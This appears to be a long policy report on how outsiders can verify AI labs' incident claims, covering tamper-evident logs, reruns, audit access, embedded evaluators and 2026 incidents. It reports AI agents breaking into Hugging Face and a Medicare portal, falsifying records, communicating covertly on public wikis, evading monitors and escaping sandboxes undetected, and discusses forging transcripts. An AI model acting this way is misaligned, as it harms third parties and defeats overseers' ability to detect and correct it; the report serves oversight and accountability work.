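A lab can make later changes to its logs detectable with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and with a sound function nobody can in practice find two files that give the same string. Each time the logging system writes a record, r_i, it joins the record to the previous hash and hashes the two together:

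h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

The two bars mean joining end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing any record changes every later hash.

If someone at Larkfield edits the weekend login record on Tuesday, the later hashes will no longer match, but Larkfield controls the whole chain and could recompute them in minutes. To prevent this, Larkfield has to give the latest hash regularly to someone outside the company. The hash is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the records, so trade secrecy is no reason to refuse.

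After the incident, the verifier recomputes the chain from the records and compares the result with the deposit. If they match, nobody has since changed, removed, inserted or reordered anything in the part of the chain that the deposit covers. With an hourly deposit, anyone who wants to rewrite a record unnoticed has at most an hour to do it. The chain can also remain verifiable after lawful deletions if each link uses a hash of the record rather than the record itself. Larkfield can then erase personal data that an agent copied, and the chain will still show that a record existed.

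A matching hash does not show that the entries were true or complete when the system wrote them. A run the system never logged leaves no gap in the chain, and a false entry gets a valid hash. Agents at OpenAI falsified some records as the system wrote them, and a hash chain would have preserved the false versions.

Wijk and colleagues mention no outside deposit of this kind. OpenAI assured them that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of redaction. The message board is less certain evidence, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. The team saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed. It thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board, but could not rule this out. A hash chain with daily deposits would have shown whether anybody had altered the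 earlier entries.

Verifiers also need accurate times in logs to compare them with other parties' records. OpenAI's transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. The team estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a website's reply. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test was also easier than the real task, because known times tend to cluster. Such estimates can put a week's events in order, but they may not be precise enough to match one command to one line in a victim's server log.

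### Keeping the model

A transcript records what a model did once, under one set of conditions. To find out what would have changed the model's behaviour, someone has to run it again, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

To rerun an incident faithfully, a verifier needs more than the model's weights. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who ran the same weights with the old instructions would probably have seen nothing odd. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep information such as these instructions and give it to investigators on request. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests recording the versions of the models and tests at the outset, before a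 preferred explanation becomes the official account.

The same post advises the lab to pause access to the model where possible while establishing whether the behaviour recurs, but these aims can conflict. OpenAI's encryption of its internal-only model was a reasonable precaution after the break-in, but it ruled out reruns. Encryption need not destroy evidence, because a lab could restore the model on isolated machines with a verifier present. The procedure for doing so is best settled before an incident.

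Reruns need statistics too, because a model can act differently each time from the same starting point. If an agent behaves well in 20 reruns out of 20, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) calls this evaluation gaming. A rerun that reproduces the attack is therefore stronger evidence than one that doesn't.

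A preserved model could also help a verifier detect altered transcripts. The verifier can feed a stored transcript back through the model and see what probability it assigns to each passage. Text inserted later might stand out as improbable. This would not expose a false command output, since the model did not write that part of the record, and a careful forger could evade this check by having the model write the replacement.

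### Can more transcripts make up for less access?

Labs resist handing over their models, so it would help to know whether a verifier can make up for limited access with more data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this in three simulated audits, each with a small neural network as the auditor. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which was their measure of computing power. They did not derive a general formula and doubt that a neat one exists.

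What helped the auditor depended heavily on the question. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor reduced the error, while a view of the model's internals added little because the outputs already showed that difference.

But when the developer cheated by returning the model's answer to some other input, an auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries it made. The auditor did better when it could see the raw score behind the answer, and better still when it could see some of the model's hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and output). Of the three audits, this one is closest to a case where a lab hands over false records.

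The last audit tested whether an auditor could identify lies among the replies of four open language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how likely it was to rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it scored 0.90 on average. Given one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers on one of the four models, but only narrowed the gap on the other three.

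No incident investigator will work under the conditions that produced these results. Goyal and colleagues knew the right answer in every case, could train the auditor on labelled examples, and controlled every level of access. Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources, but the paper's contour plots may also overstate the auditor's performance, because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data. None of the audits involved reconstructing an event, and the paper leaves logs and documents to future work. It would be a mistake to use these results to calculate how many thousand transcripts could substitute for access to one hidden layer. The case of the substituted answers supports the more modest claim that, for some questions, no amount of output can replace access.

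### When AI reads the evidence

The lie detectors also did worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. They averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on, with the most data and full access, but 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model picks a different answer under pressure, two of the detectors fell to about chance. More training data sometimes made this worse. An investigator who relies on AI to read transcripts runs a similar risk, because the misconduct in a new incident may not resemble anything the AI has been set to look for.

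METR's team used GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For every section of a transcript, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up what they found. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the team did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches.

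Some of the errors were inventions, such as when one AI agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Other results depended on how the search was worded. About 20% of agents showed an interest in one kind of misconduct under a strict reading, and around 50% under some looser ones. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, several of them false. False hits like these do limited harm because a person can read ten passages, but misses are worse. A search for unauthorised ways of communicating missed a channel that the team found only by chance, while searching for deleted messages.

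When an AI model searches the transcripts, readers should trust the cases it finds more than a statement that it found none. A person can check a quoted passage or a recorded command, but a finding of no cases depends on the model's miss rate, which nobody has measured. To look for missed cases, investigators could plant known cases in the transcripts, have people read a random sample in full, or repeat the search with another company's model, although a lab may refuse to send its transcripts to a rival.

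Relying on AI also lets the lab control how fast the verifier can read. OpenAI at first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute and raised this to 400 million by the third visit. Sol's filters against hacking also obstructed the work until OpenAI let the team use the model without them. OpenAI cooperated, but a lab that wanted to slow an inquiry could do so this way without withholding any transcripts. Still, the team judged that without AI, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

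### Reasoning that leaves no record

A transcript usually records each of an agent's actions twice, in the command and in its result. Most of the evidence of why the agent acted is in its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this written reasoning as a promising way to spot an intent to misbehave, but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. In May 2026 Taylor, summarising a study for AISI that drew on interviews with 25 experts, still described it as the most informative signal available. According to that summary, records of actions alone provide a minimum level of oversight for tasks where a harmful act is obviously incriminating.

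By December the signal was weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that monitoring relies on are declining, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's companion post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), treats understanding an incident afterwards and catching it live as parts of the same problem.

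Without writing anything down, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The previous best for any model was about six minutes. The size of the improvement is uncertain. An outside analysis from September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, gave a range of eight minutes to an hour on a similar measure.

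Newer models are better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it unprompted.

In another of its experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. A verifier who later has only the action log would have much the same evidence as that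 monitor, but more time to study it.

OpenAI expects models to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a paper by its researchers, found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these measures imperfect.

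Outsiders may not receive even the reasoning that a model writes. The Stack reported in September that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on long hacking exercises through OpenAI's ordinary interface. The raw reasoning was also more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

A verifier can establish as easily as before that Larkfield's agent logged in to the hosting firm's server, because the command and its result are still in the record. The claim that the agent was confused rather than malicious is now harder to support. A written plan to deceive remains strong evidence of malice, but finding no such plan is weaker evidence against malice than it would have been a year earlier, because the model may have been able to form a plan without writing it down.

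## Evaluators with standing access to a lab

The hosting firm in the Larkfield case wants an answer by Friday. An outside evaluator who already had a desk at Larkfield, a signed confidentiality agreement and a login for the transcript store could start on Thursday afternoon. A team invited after the break-in would first have to negotiate these arrangements. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR eight days after first disclosing its models' role, and the team then needed three visits to get enough data.

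During 2026 several labs let outsiders work with unreleased models and private data, sometimes for months. The labs set up these arrangements to assess risk in general. Whether the arrangements would help after an incident depends on how easily an assessor could switch from the agreed subject to the incident, and on who controls what the assessor publishes.

### Access before the September pledges

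From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

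METR published this in May, the same month OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes on the company's network. The warning was about right, but the pilot's month of access had ended in March, before the notes began.

The four companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public details could appear in the public one. But a company could withdraw before approving those details, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These terms are tolerable in a research pilot, but after an incident they would allow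 the lab with the most to hide to withdraw without the public knowing.

OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because its communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions or tone at their request. The published evaluation included the unflattering finding that Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The cheating made it hard to measure the length of task, in human working time, that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure robust. METR still warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and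 told them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The evaluation also shows how little an assessor may learn from access to a model. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol misbehaving and that OpenAI had shared those incidents. It published the evaluation on 26 June. OpenAI later said that a model had gained administrator control of the company's software store that same day, and that an internal team had seen agents using a message board a month earlier. METR's evaluation does not mention a message board. METR could run Sol and read its reasoning, but it relied on OpenAI to tell it what agents were doing on the company's own network. METR itself had said that checking whether models had learned to evade the monitoring would take deep access to internal systems, which an evaluation before release does not provide.

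METR got closer to that kind of access at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the lab's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. However, Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

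METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. For verification, the more useful result was a discrepancy between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

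In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider without access to the private report could not have compared it with Anthropic's earlier statement. After an incident, a verifier with the same access could compare a lab's press statement with its internal incident log, though METR's correction came more than two months after the original statement.

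METR (2026) had already contradicted Anthropic in May, finding that another section of a company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access three months later. This is some evidence that a lab will tolerate public disagreement, but it comes from one lab and one assessor, and none of these disagreements concerned a break-in that might expose the lab to lawsuits.

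### From employee-like access to the November pilots

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic also pledged to give independent evaluators working inside the company the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Taken literally, these pledges would remove the main obstacles METR's team faced in August, when it had to request its data from OpenAI. An employee can usually search internal records and ask a colleague what a log entry means.

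OpenAI published its more detailed principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document with four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and asks that the claim state the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound and whether its own staff followed the conditions in the safety case. This partly answers Cotra's complaint that labs make no claims precise enough to check. A lab could write an incident claim to the same standard by stating which period and which records it had searched.

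The principles also give labs time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, and let them request redactions. A delay makes sense when the finding is a security hole that attackers could use. It makes less sense when the finding is that the lab's public statement was wrong, because the lab can correct the statement the same day.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, Goodfire studies the internal workings of neural networks, and Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for examining how models behave. The table lists the terms of each agreement (a dash means unknown).

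| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | Interpretability researchers, number unknown | — | Number unknown; OpenAI approves each person |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors may follow | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
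| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Models' internal calculations | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected tests; many past transcripts |
| Payment | — | — | — (METR's usual policy is to take no fee) | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
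| Redaction right | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | Non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Route for disputes | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives, then the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The general protocol comes from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a delay before publication. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

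Most reactions focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. OpenAI says the pilots fulfil separate commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which the pilots do not meet. He still welcomes the pilots, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to let these assessors in. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

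### What these assessors could do after a break-in

Suppose that in the first week of January 2027 an OpenAI agent breaks into another company, and OpenAI publishes a statement much like Larkfield's.

Transluce should be on site that week, but it will be reviewing alignment tests. To look at the break-in, it would have to ask for more access, and OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That should make OpenAI more reluctant to refuse, although the public would learn of a refusal only when Transluce reported. The more serious obstacle is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Under these terms, Transluce could have studied the whole attack but published findings only about the small share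 of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and only once OpenAI had released Sol.

Even with the ban, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. Its members might learn from the report that a public statement was false and press the company to correct it. But the committee also oversaw OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident. In a later incident, it could have to rule on an outsider's access to events that it was also reviewing for the company.

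METR would be in the best position if the agent had escaped during the training run that METR is studying. METR can set its own priorities within that run, so it could change direction without permission, and it would already have the transcripts and monitoring records. If the agent had escaped from another test, METR would first have to negotiate again.

An incident might already fall within the scope of Apollo's assessment. One of the four claims it will assess is the broad denial that models have attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will have access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. It will also need to look at runs that no monitor flagged, since OpenAI's monitoring missed nearly 20,000 covert messages earlier in the year. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and another covering testing, internal use and detection. A hosting firm that needs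 an answer in two days could not wait for either.

Goodfire is the least suited to checking a public statement. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An offer of that size is an obvious conflict of interest, even though Goodfire declined it. Still, Goodfire's methods might help check the claim that is hardest to verify from transcripts, that the model was confused about whether its target was real. In the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to a model's hidden layers improved accuracy more than thousands of extra transcripts did.

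All four arrangements centre on models, training and monitoring. Checking the claim that an agent entered one server for forty minutes also requires network traffic and login records, which an expert in model behaviour may not know how to read. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike for that kind of analysis in July.

### How much time standing access would save

Having METR's staff on site at Anthropic for another purpose did not produce a quick check of the company's incidents, though this is only a rough test of whether evaluators already inside a lab can move faster. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July. Thirteen days later, METR's staff arrived for an eleven-week study of the speed of the company's research. The broader incident inquiry still needed its own agreement in September, and no findings from it had appeared by early December.

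In the Hugging Face case, an assessor with a contract that covered incidents could have saved the eight days before OpenAI and METR agreed terms, and some of the practical preparation would already have been done. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies in other industries set up for their auditors: temporary accounts, secure rooms for reading documents, and a staff member assigned to find what the auditors need. A lab can arrange all of these before an incident.

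Standing access would save less time on writing the report and on the lab's review of it. METR published its Anthropic assessment a week after its staff finished there, and its Hugging Face report ten days after its last day at OpenAI. A brief statement of whether a login happened should take less time to clear than a long report, but the lab would still need to have agreed to let the assessor make that statement.

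The larger benefit of standing access would come before the lab discloses anything. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and METR's inquiry did not cover what they knew. An assessor who could read internal chat might have seen those signs as they appeared, so the lack of Slack access is more than an inconvenience. But an assessor who sees a problem may not be able to tell anyone outside the lab. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor who learned of the agents' activity in June could have taken it to OpenAI's executives or the committee, but OpenAI would have had the right to review a report before it was made public.

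Six weeks on site cover about a ninth of the year, so a lab that wanted continuous coverage would need overlapping assessments or a permanent team. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access but has not settled the details.

### Who controls publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, which were still in progress. A month earlier, both companies had publicly endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators.

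According to the same two people, the labs fear that evaluators working inside will carry trade secrets to rivals. One of them described two precautions under discussion: having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with several competing labs, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can unintentionally pass on what they have learned. They also explain that someone who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can sometimes work out details of its design.

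The risk that an evaluator will pass a secret to a rival does not justify giving the lab control over the report, because the evaluator could do so in conversation, and no edit to the published text would stop that. Labs can instead use the usual safeguards for sensitive workplaces: limited accounts, records of which files a visitor opened, and a waiting period before taking a job with a competitor. A ban on working for competing labs at the same time would be less practical, because so few organisations can do these assessments. If it covered whole organisations, METR could not hold its present roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI. After an incident, having staff observe the evaluators would let the lab see which transcripts they had opened and prepare its answers.

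The better argument for redaction is that the text itself might help other developers, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its cuts to METR's research report. If METR is right to worry about the pace of AI research, publishing a detailed account of how one lab sped it up could make the problem worse. That is a reason to keep some evidence secret even if Anthropic's commercial interests didn't matter.

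Another person who has dealt with the labs told Reuters that the information a lab regards as secret can be the same information an outsider needs to judge the risk. Some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all and suggests that Congress obtain the full version.

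Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access the companies have promised leads to useful results. The objection in its title applies even to an honest assessor. METR's staff saw the data on Anthropic's research, but the public mostly saw their verdict, so a reader who doubts it has little to check it against. The public evidence left plenty of room for doubt, since the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

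Apollo's terms are better on redactions. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The limit on OpenAI's requests will be hard to enforce, since a lab can nearly always find another reason to call an embarrassing fact confidential. OpenAI's contract extracts from 2025 were stricter. They required written approval to publish and made the terms of the agreement itself confidential, whereas Apollo and Transluce have published many of theirs.

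Trade secrets matter less to most incident claims than to a study of research methods. Larkfield's address, the time of a login and the files an agent copied reveal nothing about how Larkfield trains its models. A lab would have better grounds for withholding the details of a security flaw, but only until someone fixes it. The overlap that Reuters describes arises again when a verifier tries to explain why the model attacked, because the answer may lie in its training. That was one of the subjects OpenAI redacted from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

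### Testers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside a lab, but they can buy access to released models like any other customer, and some labs have offered approved researchers special terms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these programmes were a poor substitute for independence. From informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, they had the impression that admission depended on knowing someone at the company and that unsuccessful applicants might hear nothing. They also described researchers losing their accounts without warning or appeal because their tests broke rules meant to stop misuse.

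An outsider who wanted to see whether a released model would repeat an attack could immediately run into the company's usage rules. The obvious test is to give the model a mock server and a stranger's password and watch what it does, but the company's automated filters could flag this as a customer planning a real attack. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a safe harbor with two parts. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed the company's policy for reporting flaws. The technical part would stop the company from suspending their accounts for the same work, for instance by letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies. The US Department of Justice had already advised in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that did not oblige any company to keep an account open.

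Safe harbors would make outside testing easier and more independent, since the tester would owe the lab nothing, but they would not give anyone access to an internal-only model. Suppose a university team runs Larkfield's released model on a mock server 1,000 times and it never uses the stranger's password. By the earlier rule for samples with no hits, the released model's rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. That limit does not apply to the agent that got out over the weekend, which may have had different training, different instructions and no filters. If the released model did use the password, that would be a good reason to question Larkfield about its other models, but it would not show what any of them had done.

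Deeper access to the released model would not solve this. Charnock and colleagues divide model access into three levels. A black-box tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A grey-box tester also gets a limited view of its internal calculations, and a white-box tester sees all of them and can retrain the model. A white-box tester could learn a great deal about the model Larkfield sells and still know nothing about the other one. Customers don't get even full black-box access, because safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits can keep a sample too small to be informative.

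Invited testers have often had a related problem, since labs tended to show them a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was about to become an embedded evaluator. The facts still support the conclusion, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

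## Evidence held by victims, outside researchers and the press

Outsiders had no access to OpenAI's internal-only models, but the company's agents left records on other people's systems and messages on public websites. Victims, volunteers and reporters could study these traces without asking OpenAI, and they exposed several of the 2026 incidents this way. They missed others, because an agent can break into a system without the owner noticing.

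### What Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. Software that uses an AI model to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and within hours had worked out the order of the attack, which credentials the intruders had touched, and which activity was only a decoy. They had first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender's log from an attacker's plans. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which a smaller victim might not have had the hardware to do.

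The company could describe the harm fairly precisely. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and staff found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. Staff were still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. They knew much less about the attacker. They could tell it was an autonomous system of agents, and suggested that it ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted downloadable one. Both guesses were wrong, since most of the agents ran on OpenAI's internal-only prototype.

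On 27 July Hugging Face published a full technical timeline. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows the daily count jumping from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July. METR's team later found in OpenAI's transcripts that hundreds of agents had joined the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. Different parties held the logs and the transcripts, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between METR's report and OpenAI's.

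The victim's timeline appeared 30 days before OpenAI's technical report. The day after the timeline appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that he was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had got out. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI later said that it had begun working with Hugging Face immediately and told the public "the very next day". That is accurate counting from 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. By then the public had known about the intrusion for four days, but did not know who was behind it.

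### The German wiki

The moderator of DseWiki, a German site for programmers, was the first person to notice OpenAI's agents there, and took their posts for spam on 2 June. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents began posting on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, mostly to share answers to a timed test. When they saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Business Today (2026) reported that the moderator had spent tens of hours deleting pages by hand.

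Nobody publicly connected the posts with OpenAI until September. After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and three colleagues looked for other stray agents. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website a restricted agent might still be able to write to, and its answers included old wikis. They found DseWiki in late August and gave their report to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September.

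In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported what sources told them, which a web search could not have found. Two people said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Four people said attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and nothing on the wiki can settle that dispute.

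Before the report was published, OpenAI said it could not respond because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it a copy. It confirmed the incident the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the full statement, in which the company said it had considered the episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a poor reason for staying silent when the agents had written thousands of messages on a stranger's website. Readers of OpenAI's earlier papers could not have learned about this wiki or its moderator's problem.

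European regulators may have heard about the incident earlier. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the European Commission had received an incident report but would not say when. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to send one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the agents' use of the wiki doesn't fit neatly into either category.

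Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones. Reuters counted at least ten, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. Fortune (2026) counted twelve, with activity before and after the period covered in the first report.

### Government websites

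In an Australian case, OpenAI found a breach that the victim had not noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal.

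OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government caused some of the delay, but 83 of the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement had passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July, five weeks after the Medicare breach.

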